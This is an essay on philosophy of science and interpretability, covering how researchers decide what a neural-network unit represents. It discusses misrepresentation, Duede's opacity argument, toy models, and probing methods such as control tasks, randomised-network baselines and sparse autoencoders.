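Correlation cannot account for this possibility of error. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, and then reaches to the left for an object on the right. Let r be a state that is normally 1 when the object is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. The glasses swap these values. If left and right are equally common, learning r removes one bit of uncertainty about the object's position with or without the glasses (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers). The statistical dependence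 is equally strong in both cases, so it gives no reason to call either state mistaken.

If representation is only correlation, a researcher can also explain away any apparent error. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area that responds to faces responds to outlets in the same way. At Level 1, the area correctly represents "a face or something that looks like one", so it does not misrepresent the outlet. Whenever a unit fires for the wrong thing, a researcher can add that thing to the list of what the unit represents, and the response no longer counts as an error.

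Some definitions of information rule out error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, on which a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there really is a fire. It points out that if every representation had to carry information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. A looser definition might require only that the state make a fire more probable. Smoke would then carry the information that there is a fire even when there is none. But smoke also makes "a fire or a smoke machine" more probable, and the looser definition doesn't determine which of the two the smoke represents.

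Deciding what counts as a mistake requires a standard other than correlation. At Level 2, that standard can come from a task or from an assumption about the reader. If the brain area's job is to help identify other people, its response to an outlet is an error. If the reader can only draw a straight boundary between two groups of activations, the cases that fall on the wrong side are errors, even if a more flexible reader could have separated the groups. At Level 3, the standard comes from effects. When a robot's hand closes on empty space, an investigator looks for the state that had the effect it would have had if an object had been there.

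The prism glasses example suggests another possibility at Level 3, which Baker and colleagues call misuse. The wearer's visual system still has good information about where the object is, but the system that guides the hand uses it as if the wearer had no glasses on. The same failed grasp can therefore be described either as a false representation or as a sound one that the rest of the system uses wrongly.

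The task a network was trained on is an obvious candidate for the standard of correctness. It determines which outputs are wrong, but not which hidden states are. Ordinary training scores only the output, and a wrong output can come from a false hidden state or from errors in how later layers use a correct one.

### Criteria for language, belief and concepts

Several philosophers have turned these ideas into criteria that researchers could apply to networks. Harding (2023), in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, proposed three criteria for whether a pattern of activations in a language model represents a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The information criterion requires that the pattern bear information about the property. The use criterion requires that the model use this information to perform its task. The misrepresentation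 criterion requires that the pattern be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property.

Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". A pattern that represents the subject's number should differ between "keys" and "key", and the model should rely on it to choose between "are" and "is". If the nearby singular "cabinet" sometimes pushes the pattern to the value for "singular", and the model then writes "is", a researcher who knows what the pattern represents can explain the mistake. Harding, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails.

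*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against the third criterion, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. This seems right about explanation. A correct state can lead to a wrong answer if later layers process it incorrectly, and a false state can lead to a right answer by luck, so an explanation also has to include how the model uses the state. But the possibility of error still helps make a claim about representation testable, because a claim that counts no activation as a mistake fits every result. For example, someone who says that a pattern represents whether the subject is singular or plural has to call it wrong when it takes the value for "singular" after "The keys".

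Claims that a model has beliefs call for stricter standards than claims that it represents grammar. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy means that the internal state said to be a belief should generally be right on questions whose answers the model can be expected to have learned. Coherence means that the probabilities it assigns should be consistent. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Uniformity means that the same kind of state should work across subjects, so a direction that separates true from false sentences about cities should also separate true from false sums. Use means that the model's behaviour should depend on the state.

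Accuracy is not enough to show that a direction represents truth. Suppose a direction responds to pairs of words that often occur together. It gives a high value to "Paris is in France" and a low value to "Paris is in Peru", so on a long list of such sentences it looks like a representation of truth. But it also gives a high value to "Paris is not in France", which contains the same pair, so it fails on coherence. It may also fail completely to distinguish true sums from false ones.

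Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy standard with Harding's information criterion and consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, which makes sense because a state that they assess for truth can already be false. The standard of use is harder to apply to beliefs than to grammar. A plural subject takes a plural verb, so the investigator knows what the output should be. But a model that takes a sentence to be true might assert it, deny it in a piece of fiction or leave it out, depending on the request. The high-level procedure that connects the belief to the output is also opaque. One sign of use is that the model's answers get worse as the supposed belief becomes less accurate.

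Freiesleben sets two conditions for representing concepts in general. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates for instances of the concept (coactivation) and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions (functional role). They follow from two roles that Freiesleben thinks any concept has: it applies to some things and not to others, and it lets whoever has learned it perform certain tasks. A part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network could no longer solve sums it used to solve. The conditions also fit ordinary science, where the variable m in Newton's law of gravity represents mass because a larger m leads to the prediction of a stronger pull.

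Read literally, the two conditions count too many things as representations. A unit that always outputs 1, and on which every later unit depends, would meet both conditions for representing cats, because it is active for every picture of a cat and removing it destroys the network's ability to recognise cats. It would also meet them for everything else the network can recognise. Freiesleben surely doesn't mean to count this unit as a representation of cats, since a concept has to exclude some things. The conditions should also require that the part be inactive when the concept does not apply, and that removing it damage tasks involving the concept much more than other tasks.

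### The basketball unit under each test

For the unit from the beginning, h = max(0, orange + round − 1), the verdict depends heavily on the test. Suppose an investigator has 100 pictures: 20 of basketballs, 5 of oranges, 45 of white volleyballs and 30 of traffic cones. The unit fires for the 25 pictures of basketballs and oranges. The chance that a picture shows a basketball is 20 per cent overall and 80 per cent when the unit fires, so the unit passes at Level 1. The rule "basketball if h is above 0.5" is right about 95 of the 100 pictures and wrong only about the oranges, so the unit does well at Level 2. Both results depend on the choice of pictures. Without the oranges the rule would be perfect, and with 20 oranges in the set, only half the pictures that make the unit fire would show basketballs.

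At Level 3, what the unit represents depends on the rest of the network. If every later weight on h is zero, the unit represents nothing. Suppose instead that the network classifies objects by whether they bounce, and that it outputs "bounces" for a basketball because h is 1. Raising h from 0 to 1 for a traffic cone then makes the network output "bounces", as replacing the cone with a basketball would. But replacing the cone with any other orange, round object would have the same effect, so "orange and round" also passes the test.

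Scientists have disagreed for decades over a similar question about frogs. A region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and triggers the movement that catches prey, but experiments haven't settled whether the region represents food or small moving objects.

When the network is shown an orange and outputs "bounces", one can say that the unit misrepresented the fruit as a basketball. One can also say that the unit correctly represented something orange and round, and that the error was in the later layers, which output "bounces" for such things. An engineer might retrain the unit to ignore fruit under the first description, or give the later layers another input under the second. Either repair could work, and the choice of description hardly matters in a case this simple, but it would matter to someone who wanted to reuse the unit as a basketball detector in another network.

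Herrmann and Levinstein designed their standards for beliefs, but two of them, coherence and uniformity, reveal problems here that the other tests miss. If the network also has a unit for fruit, both units will fire for an orange. Nothing is both a basketball and a fruit, so this is a failure of coherence, and an investigator can see that something is wrong even without correct labels. The claim also fails on uniformity, because the input "orange" is always 0 in black-and-white photographs, so the unit never fires for a basketball in them.

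The table compares the verdicts on some of these cases. "Linear" means that the reader may use only a weighted sum and a cut-off.

| State and claim | Level 1 | Level 2 (linear) | Level 3 | Harding | Freiesleben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball unit with later weights of zero: "basketball" | Passes | Passes, with errors on oranges | Fails | Fails on use | Coactivation only |
| Basketball unit that leads to "bounces": "basketball" | Passes | Passes, with errors on oranges | Passes, and so does "orange and round" | Passes | Passes |
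| Retina's signal: identity of the object | Passes | Fails | Passes | Depends on how information is measured | Functional role, but damage to the retina affects all vision |
| Two units in the car counter: number of cats | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails on use | Coactivation only |
| Unit that always outputs 1: "cat" | Fails | Fails | Fails, although removal has large effects | Fails on information | Passes as worded |

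### One definition or several

One response to such differences is to choose the best definition and insist on it. *Representation in large language models* seeks a general account and criticises Harding's criteria for tying representation to a particular task. It does not consider this a serious fault, because Harding wanted criteria for practical work on language, but it considers such relativity best avoided in a general account. This view has some merit, because if a unit represents grammatical number when the model chooses a verb but not when it translates the same sentence, "represents" describes an episode in the network's operation more than a lasting feature of the network. Freiesleben wants strict conditions for a different reason. Without them, researchers who find that a unit responds to wheels can say that it represents wheels, and no later result counts against their claim.

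Baker and colleagues defend several definitions without ranking them, because each suits different research. An engineer who wants to adapt a trained network to a new task needs to know whether it contains the right information in a usable format, regardless of whether the original network used that information. Someone who memorises a sentence in a foreign language by its sound has a state that at first has almost no effect on how they understand the language, but becomes useful as they learn what the words mean. A definition that required present use would exclude this state just when a researcher studying learning would want to follow it.

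They also think the variety of definitions weakens the dispute over whether brains or machines "really" have representations. On their view, a researcher can ask whether a network has the structure a given level requires, but there may be no further fact about which structure is true representation. They grant that some debates need more than any of the three levels provides. A patient with blindsight, who reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field, can still respond to objects there, so a state can influence behaviour without being conscious. Someone who takes representation to be the mark of a mind must also mean more than information and use, because a system could plausibly meet the requirements of all three levels without having a mind.

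The case for several definitions is convincing as long as each claim states which one it uses, but researchers often leave this out. At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representations and which they used in their publications. Some thought at Level 3 but published at Level 2, or thought at Level 2 but published at Level 1, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, and it did not measure how common the gap is in machine learning, but it shows how a misunderstanding could arise even among careful people. For example, a team that can decode "deception" from a model's activations may write that the model represents deception and believe that the model also uses this state. Readers may then adopt that belief although nobody has tested it.

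## The argument that opacity blocks direct checking

The simplest way to check what a unit represents would be to read it from the network's weights. Duede argues that people generally can't do this for trained networks, because they don't know what algorithm a network has learned or how its parts carry it out. The argument is about representation in the relational sense.

### The steps of the argument

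With the conclusion as revised in 2025, Duede's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A part of a network represents an aspect of the target only if the part corresponds to that aspect.
2. To establish this by inspection, people would have to work out from the units and weights whether they relate to aspects of the target, and how.
3. Trained networks are structurally opaque, so people cannot evaluate how the units and weights relate to aspects of the target.
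4. Trained networks are algorithmically opaque, so people cannot evaluate whether the units and weights relate to aspects of the target at all.
5. Therefore nobody can establish by inspection that a part of a trained network represents an aspect of the target.
6. In general, nothing else gives people a good reason to believe that it does.
7. Therefore people have, in general, no good reason to believe that these networks contain stable parts that each represent a part of the target.

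Suppose a network predicts where Mars will appear in the sky. It might compute orbits around the Sun, or it might find similar nights in old records and average the positions that followed. Some combination of its units may hold the distance between Mars and the Sun if it computes orbits, but it need not hold that distance anywhere if it matches nights. An astronomer who doesn't know which procedure the network follows can't tell whether any of its parts relate to that distance, which is the problem in step 4. Even with proof that the network computes orbits, the astronomer would still face the problem in step 3, which is to find the units that hold the distance and learn how many kilometres a value of 3.2 represents.

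Duede stresses that the argument concerns only what people have reason to believe, and does not show that rich representations are absent. The network may well have a unit that tracks the distance to the Sun perfectly.

Opacity supports the argument up to and including step 5, and step 6 needs separate support. Duede offers some by criticising common beliefs about how networks compose and distribute features, but evidence from experiments on networks could still prove step 6 false.

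Step 2 also has a difficulty, because inspection alone doesn't reveal what the parts of even a transparent model stand for. Somebody has to supply the labels, as with the basketball unit. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) point out that the interpretation of a deep network may rest entirely on what people take its inputs and outputs to mean. Reading the weights better wouldn't supply labels for the units in between.

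### A box with nothing hidden

Some people deny that a network is opaque if every number in it can be inspected. Robin Hill, a lecturer in computer science, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that deep learning is a "white box". Hill was answering Matt Welsh, who had claimed in the same magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work. In Hill's view, people are puzzled only because they expect a dog classifier to have one node for a wet nose and another for fur, when there is no reason for it to have either. People may themselves recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head, and mention the nose and fur only when someone asks. Past societies explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but we would not expect to find a node for phlegm in a modern network.

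Duede can accept that every number in a model is visible. Hill writes that we know exactly how deep learning works, which is true of the learning algorithm but not of the algorithm the model learns, and Duede's argument concerns the latter. Hill adds that we just can't force the results into our familiar concepts, which is close to what Humphreys called representational opacity.

Hill goes further than Duede and calls the search for meaningful nodes misguided. This is too strong, because the lack of a reason to expect a unit for noses isn't evidence that there is none, and researchers have found units that track quotation marks and line length.

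Hill's discussion of word vectors suggests that whether a network contains human concepts depends on its training data. The program word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, and simple arithmetic on the lists for "king", "male" and "female" gives a list close to the one for "queen". Hill finds this unsurprising because the data came from people and so already contained human categories. By the same reasoning, a network trained on human writing is more likely to contain human concepts than one trained on data about light or particle collisions.

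Even perfect inspection might reveal features that nobody has a word for. Wetzel and colleagues note that someone could learn which features of the world a model tracks, and what each unit does in tracking them, and still find the features inscrutable. For example, the unit that fires for cat heads, car bodies and bees might represent exactly that mixture, in which case there would be nothing more to learn about its content.

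### Opacity that shrinks

Steps 3 and 4 are about what "people" cannot evaluate, but Humphreys defined opacity relative to a particular agent at a particular time. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a deadline to the definition, so that a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't survey its steps in time. Schliesser sets aside whether this inability comes from physical reality or only from a judgement that surveying the steps would cost too much. The difference matters for Duede's argument because, if cost is the obstacle, a laboratory with enough money and patience could make one network transparent to its own staff while it stayed opaque to everyone else.

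Wetzel and colleagues likewise hold that a model's opacity depends on the observer's sophistication. They also argue that training often leads a deep network to simple internal representations, even when the model is complex, which gives some hope that better tools will find them.

Most tools produce a simpler model of the network instead of letting people read the network itself, and Wetzel and colleagues warn that this model can be a highly unreliable guide to the original. One common method approximates a network near a single input by a straight line. For the unit h = max(0, a + b − 1) at a = 0.3 and b = 0.3, a + b − 1 is −0.4, so h is 0 and small changes to either input leave it at 0. The line is flat, which suggests that neither input matters. At a = 0.8 and b = 0.8, h is 0.6, and raising either input by 0.1 raises h by 0.1, which suggests that both matter equally. Each line is accurate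 near its own input, but neither shows that h stays at 0 until a + b exceeds 1.

A researcher who relies on such a tool therefore has to show that it is trustworthy. Nobody knows the true workings of a trained network, so the researcher can't check the tool's results against them. The researcher can test the tool on networks compiled by hand from known programs. Success there is encouraging, but trained networks may be organised quite differently.

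The objection is right that opacity can shrink, so Duede's conclusion should be limited to a particular time. We may lack good reasons in 2025 and have them in 2035. But the objection doesn't establish that the new reasons will come from inspection. They seem more likely to come from tools whose results need supporting evidence too.

### Knowledge without inspection

Much of science relies on indirect evidence. Nobody has seen the Earth's core, but seismologists know that its outer part is liquid because shear waves from earthquakes, which can't travel through liquid, don't pass through it. If indirect evidence is good enough for the core, it could be good enough for a hidden unit, and then step 6 would be false. This is the strongest objection to Duede's argument because it doesn't depend on rejecting any of Duede's claims about inspection.

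The best reply is that seismologists have a well-tested theory of how waves move through solids and liquids, which rules out a solid outer core. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a network must behave if one of its units represents electric charge. Suppose unit 212 of a chemistry network gives higher readings for compounds with a higher charge. It may represent charge, something that usually accompanies charge, or a habit of the laboratories that measured the compounds. Without a theory that excludes the alternatives, the readings support all three.

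Freeborn's more optimistic account has a similar gap. On this account, a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable "bridge principles" couple that model to the target, and the system supports reliable prediction. Researchers can test the predictions without examining the network's internals. But a network that matched similar nights might also predict Mars's position well, so good predictions don't establish which internal model the network has or what connects that model to the planet.

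This reply weakens the objection but does not defeat it. Wetzel and colleagues say that it is usually easy to verify whether a network's features match a concept researchers already have in mind, but very difficult to discover a new concept with no initial idea of what it might be. A chemist who suspects that unit 212 follows charge can compare its readings with the charges of a thousand compounds. The chemist can add compounds in which charge varies independently of the properties that usually accompany it, and can include data from other laboratories. The chemist can do all this without a general theory of networks, but not without a candidate concept to compare the readings with.

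Step 6 is therefore hardest to defend for familiar concepts, where people can say in advance what would count against the claim. It is much more plausible for chemistry that isn't yet in the textbooks, which is the chemistry scientists would most like to find inside a network.

### Idealised models and toy models

Duede doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using deep networks as models. They may treat a network, at most, as they treat a highly idealised model whose important properties belong to the whole. Besides the lattice gas, one example is the Ising model of a magnet. It is a grid on which every site has the value +1 or −1, like a tiny magnet that points up or down, and neighbouring sites tend to take the same value. The magnetisation of a grid with N sites is the average of their values:

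M = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

If four sites have the values +1, +1, +1 and −1, M is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 whichever site has the −1, so no single site holds the magnetisation. Physicists compare the behaviour of the whole grid with that of a real magnet, for instance as the temperature rises.

Physicists can explain why very different materials behave like the Ising model near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, so they know when the details the model leaves out don't matter. But a chemist using a general-purpose neural network usually knows only that its predictions have been good so far.

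Sullivan counts the Ising model among the toy models she compares with machine learning, and draws a more hopeful lesson from them. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, played on a checkerboard. Each piece is a resident who moves if less than a certain percentage of their neighbours are of the same kind. The board ends up segregated. No real city works this way, since moving costs money, institutions discriminate and people move for many reasons. Yet the model supports the true and rather modest claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even weak preferences about their neighbours' race.

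Sullivan adopts an interpretive view from the philosopher James Nguyen, on which this is enough for representation. A model represents its target if there is a key that turns facts about the model into true claims about the target, even if the two aren't similar. A colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama looks less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows how to convert it can draw the same conclusions from it. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a pixel with the value 55 in the inverted picture had the value 200 in the original.

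Sullivan applies this to a network that classifies moles as melanoma or harmless. Its designers shrank the training photographs to 299 by 299 pixels, and Michael Tamir and Elay Shech have argued that such distortions can make a model represent its target less well. Sullivan replies that the right key can take the resizing into account. The comparison with the inverted photograph isn't quite fair, though, because shrinking a photograph usually loses information, while inverting it doesn't. If two neighbouring pixels with the values 100 and 200 become one pixel with the value 150, no key can recover the original values, since two pixels of 150 would have given the same result. The smaller picture can still support true claims about the mole, but only less detailed ones.

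Sullivan describes a two-part key for the trained network itself. The first part is an interpretability method that translates the network's weights into features people understand, such as differences in pigmentation. The second part connects these features to real moles and yields a cautious claim, for example that such differences may indicate melanoma. This is a "how-possibly" explanation, which describes how something could come about without showing that it does. Doctors would need evidence from patients to show that the differences do indicate melanoma.

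The two accounts differ in tone but are largely compatible. Sullivan accepts that some lower-level parts of a network may represent nothing, provided that facts about the whole model can be translated. She also acknowledges that nobody may know the right key for a given network, and suggests that this may be where opacity becomes a problem. Duede's argument is about the same problem. The main difference is that Sullivan accepts that a network can represent its target through a key people have yet to find, while Duede asks what people are entitled to believe before they find it, a question that a doctor who wants to act on the network's internal states has to ask.

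Sullivan would prefer scientists to worry less about representation and more about "idealisation failure", which occurs when a model's simplifications prevent it from giving any understanding of the target. For instance, a test for spurious correlations could reveal that a network ignores the factors that make a real difference. This is sensible advice, but Sullivan leaves open what exactly makes an idealisation fail. People would also need some idea of which simplifications a network has learned before they could judge them, so they would still have to interpret its internals.

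### The burden of proof

Duede puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to have found a representation. This seems fair for specific claims. Scientists who put a variable into a traditional model have to say what it stands for. A chemist who claims that unit 212 stands for charge is asking readers to trust that interpretation just as much, even though the chemist didn't build the unit to represent charge.

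It would be unfair to set a burden of proof that only direct inspection could meet. Neuroscientists can't tell what a brain cell responds to just by tracing its connections, yet they gather evidence for and against claims about such cells. Claims about networks should be held to the same standard as claims about brains, and network researchers have the advantage of being able to record every unit and repeat any experiment exactly.

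Duede's conclusion, stated "in general", also covers some very different networks. If designers build knowledge of the target into a network's architecture, as Kieval recommends, scientists have some reason to expect a corresponding structure before they look. Wetzel and colleagues report many such designs in physics. A claim about such a network, or about human concepts in a network trained on human writing, should require less evidence than a claim about an unfamiliar concept in a general-purpose network.

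Someone who says that a language model only matches words, and represents nothing beyond them, is also making a claim about its internals and has to support it. If inspection can't show that a representation is present, it can't rule one out either.

### Representations that people might never understand

In 2017, Humphreys and Alvarado considered a more radical possibility than Duede does, that some machine representations are "permanently unknowable" to people. In Ratti's reconstruction of the reasoning, people design the hardware and the architecture, but the computer constructs the details of the internal representations, which may refer to aspects of the world that people cannot interpret. As long as scientists can translate what a machine does into the terms of their own field, they can judge it by their own standards. Humphreys thought that no such translation is possible for some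 systems, and that science could then stop being centred on human beings.

Psychiatrists traditionally help choose the features that a model uses, such as the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan, and can defend each choice. Scientists could lose this ability with a convolutional network, which derives its own features by taking weighted sums over small regions of the scan. Those features may predict an illness well without measuring anything that psychiatrists have a name for.

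Humphreys's suggestion is in tension with Duede's argument, because people would have to know that a pattern represents something before they could know that it represents something beyond human understanding. Wetzel and colleagues observe that it is often unclear whether hidden variables carry information about the source of the data or are artefacts. A pattern that no one has managed to interpret might represent a concept that no human could grasp, or it might be an accident of training that represents nothing. The failed attempts would look the same in both cases. Permanently unknowable representations are therefore possible, but failure to interpret a network is weak evidence that it has any.

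Ratti rejects Humphreys's pessimism on different grounds, by asking how much control scientists keep over their work. This control comes in degrees and has two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires a method to respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept. The second, "tracing", requires at least some scientists to be able to explain, by those standards, how the method works. Biologists who use the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory procedure for copying DNA, can check each step against accepted benchmarks and explain how they got the result. They can't do this for the internal representations of a deep network.

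But those representations are only one part of a machine learning system. People also define the problem, gather the data, choose how to train the network and decide what counts as success. Ratti shows how much judgement these choices involve. Even a preference for systems that use few resources is ambiguous, because researchers might measure resources by elapsed time, arithmetic operations or passes through the training data.

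The choice between precision and recall has more obvious consequences. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose 80 patients in a hospital's records have tumours. With a strict cut-off, a network flags 50 patients, of whom 40 have tumours, so its precision is 80 per cent (40/50) and its recall is 50 per cent (40/80). With a looser cut-off, it flags 100 patients, of whom 70 have tumours, so precision falls to 70 per cent and recall rises to 87.5 per cent. Deciding whether finding 30 more patients with tumours is worth 20 more false alarms requires a human judgement about the harms.

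Ratti doesn't claim that control is complete. Networks also influence what scientists try to do. Because networks are better at sorting tumours than at revealing mechanisms, molecular biologists who rely on them may gradually turn to questions they can answer with networks.

This is a good answer to the fear that machines will push scientists out of science, but it doesn't make internal representations any easier to know. In the tumour example, the doctors can change which patients the network flags by moving the cut-off, which leaves every hidden activation unchanged. They can therefore control the decision that matters to patients without learning anything about what any unit represents.

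To learn what a unit represents, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on reading the weights. They can record the unit's activation for inputs they already understand, or change the activation and see what happens to the output. Duede's argument against inspection leaves open how much either kind of experiment can establish.

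## Evidence from reading information out of a network

Researchers who want to know whether a layer represents sentiment can record its activations for film reviews they have already labelled positive or negative, and look for a difference between the two groups. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes often predict accurately, but they can also do so on untrained networks, so researchers need a baseline to compare a probe's score with.

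### Training and testing a probe

Take BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In its standard version each layer produces 768 activations for every word or word fragment. A researcher collects 300 labelled sentences from film reviews, runs them through BERT without changing its weights, and averages one layer's activations over the words of each sentence. Every sentence is now a list of 768 numbers, h₁ to h₇₆₈. A linear probe computes

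score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights and constant, until its predictions match the labels as well as possible.

A perfect match on those 300 sentences is worthless as evidence, because a probe could match 300 coin flips just as well. The probe only has to give a score of 1 to each positive sentence and −1 to each negative one, which makes 300 equations, and it has 769 adjustable numbers to solve them with. If the points are in general position (here, if no point lies in the flat surface that passes through the others), a solution exists whatever the labels are. Similarly, a straight line on a sheet of paper can separate three points in every possible way unless they lie on one line, but it can't separate the four corners of a square when only opposite corners share a label. In 768 dimensions,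 a probe can separate up to 769 points in general position whatever their labels are, and with 770 points there are some labelings it can't separate.

The coin-flip probe would be right about half the time on new sentences, so researchers test a probe on sentences left out of its training. With only 300 sentences, they usually use cross-validation. They split the set into ten groups of 30, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. They still need to compare the result with a baseline, because if 80 per cent of the reviews are positive, a probe that labels every review "positive" scores 80 per cent.

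High accuracy on new sentences shows that a weighted sum can recover the label from the activations. This establishes usability, the second of the three levels of representation, but not that the network uses the information. Low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes for comparing layers, auditing a network for sensitive information and finding hypotheses to test by other means.

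New sentences also can't show which of two properties a neuron responds to if the two always occur together in those sentences. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training text mentions men only as doctors and doctors only as men. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. It might respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or to men, which would be harmless. As with the basketball unit and the orange, only sentences that mention one without the other can show which it responds to.

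### What an untrained network passes on

It is possible to read sentiment from a network with random weights because the network still computes its activations from the input, and most random calculations don't destroy the information in their input.

Let e be the number of times a review contains "excellent" and b the number of times it contains "boring". Two units receive these counts, and someone picks their weights at random and happens to get

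u = max(0, 2e + b)

v = max(0, e + 3b)

Neither unit has learned anything about films. Since the counts are never negative, the cut-off at zero never matters, and

e − b = (4u − 3v) / 5

For a review that uses "excellent" twice and "boring" once, u and v are both 5, and the formula correctly gives 1. A linear probe only has to learn the weights 4 and −3 to tell which word is more common, which is a fair guide to sentiment in many reviews. With other random weights, the cut-off would lose some information, but a layer with hundreds of units has many different mixtures from which a probe can recover it.

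In a language model with random weights, each word starts out as a random list of numbers. The list for "excellent" is meaningless, but it is the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe trained on labeled reviews can learn that it goes with positive ones. The probe learns about sentiment from the labels and uses the network only to tell the words apart.

### Control tasks and properties the network never needed

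John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed one side of this problem in 2019, when the networks that people probed were much smaller than today's. They wanted to know how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Their control tasks give every word a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs, so that "cat" might always belong to class 7. No network can have learned these labels in training, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. They defined

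selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In a hypothetical example, a linear probe might label parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy and score 65 per cent on the control task, giving it a selectivity of 30 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer might score 96 and 92 per cent. Although more accurate, it provides much weaker evidence about the network because its selectivity is only 4 points. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a related measure that considers both how complex a probe has to be and how accurate it is.

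A control task changes the labels but not the network, so it cannot show which part of the network supplied the information. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data built so that a property such as verb tense did not help. Probes still recovered the property well above chance, and much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors given to the networks. A probe can therefore find tense in a layer simply because the words carried it and nothing removed it. These results are old, but the reasoning does not depend on the size of the network.

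### The randomised BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, activity in some spots in its brain appeared related to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT. The experiment ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then summarised each layer by its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested each component for a correlation with sentiment. Some components passed the usual threshold for significance. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences that were not in its training data.

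These two results have different causes. The first is largely a matter of running many tests. Suppose someone tests 20 components in each of 12 layers, or 240 in all, and counts a correlation as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong 5 per cent of the time. If none of the components has anything to do with sentiment, the expected number of false positives is

240 × 0.05 = 12

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 240, or about 0.0002, and the chance of even one false positive falls to at most 5 per cent. *The Dead Salmons* deliberately omits the correction to show what an uncorrected analysis returns, and describes its weak correlations as unlikely to survive it.

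The correction does not address the second result, because the probe's success may not be due to chance. A random network passes on information about words, and words indicate sentiment. If a probe on a random network gets 60 per cent of 1,000 balanced test sentences right, it is more than six standard errors above guessing, which easily passes the corrected threshold. Collecting more data would make the result more certain. Comparing the probe with guessing is a mistake when the claim is that the network learned something in training.

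A randomised-network test makes the right comparison. Researchers run the same analysis on many copies of the network with fresh random weights, and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. If they use B random copies and k of them match or beat the trained network, the estimated p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is the smallest value 100 copies can give. A researcher who tests 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which requires at least 239 copies.

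*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three properties that researchers often claim to find in language models, using 100 random copies for each. For sentiment, it used 1,000 film-review sentences and the ordinary trained BERT. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones on any layer, although the later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers did better than the random networks, and their lead was much smaller than their lead over the simple baseline.

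The third property was location. In one of the better-known claims about representations, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that language models contain linear representations of space. The test used a probe on Pythia-160m, a small open-weight language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of the places in their data. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. When the vectors passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. In the trained network it rose slightly, and the last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The improvement was modest; the gap is large in standard deviations mainly because the random networks differ little from one another. Training apparently did add some information about location, but most of what the probe found was already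 in the word vectors for the names.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Averaging over a sentence also favors the random networks, since an average of word vectors ignores word order and is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A property that depends on word order would be a fairer test of what BERT's layers do, and *The Dead Salmons* suggests trying a property that a probe cannot read directly from the words.

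### Sparse autoencoders

Somebody has to choose a property before training a probe for it. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find the properties themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. If x is the list of activations, each d is a direction and each z is zero or more, then

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

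For any one input, nearly all the z's are zero. In the original version, training minimises the squared difference between the two sides plus a penalty, λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ), where λ sets how strong the penalty is. Later versions instead limit how many directions can be active.

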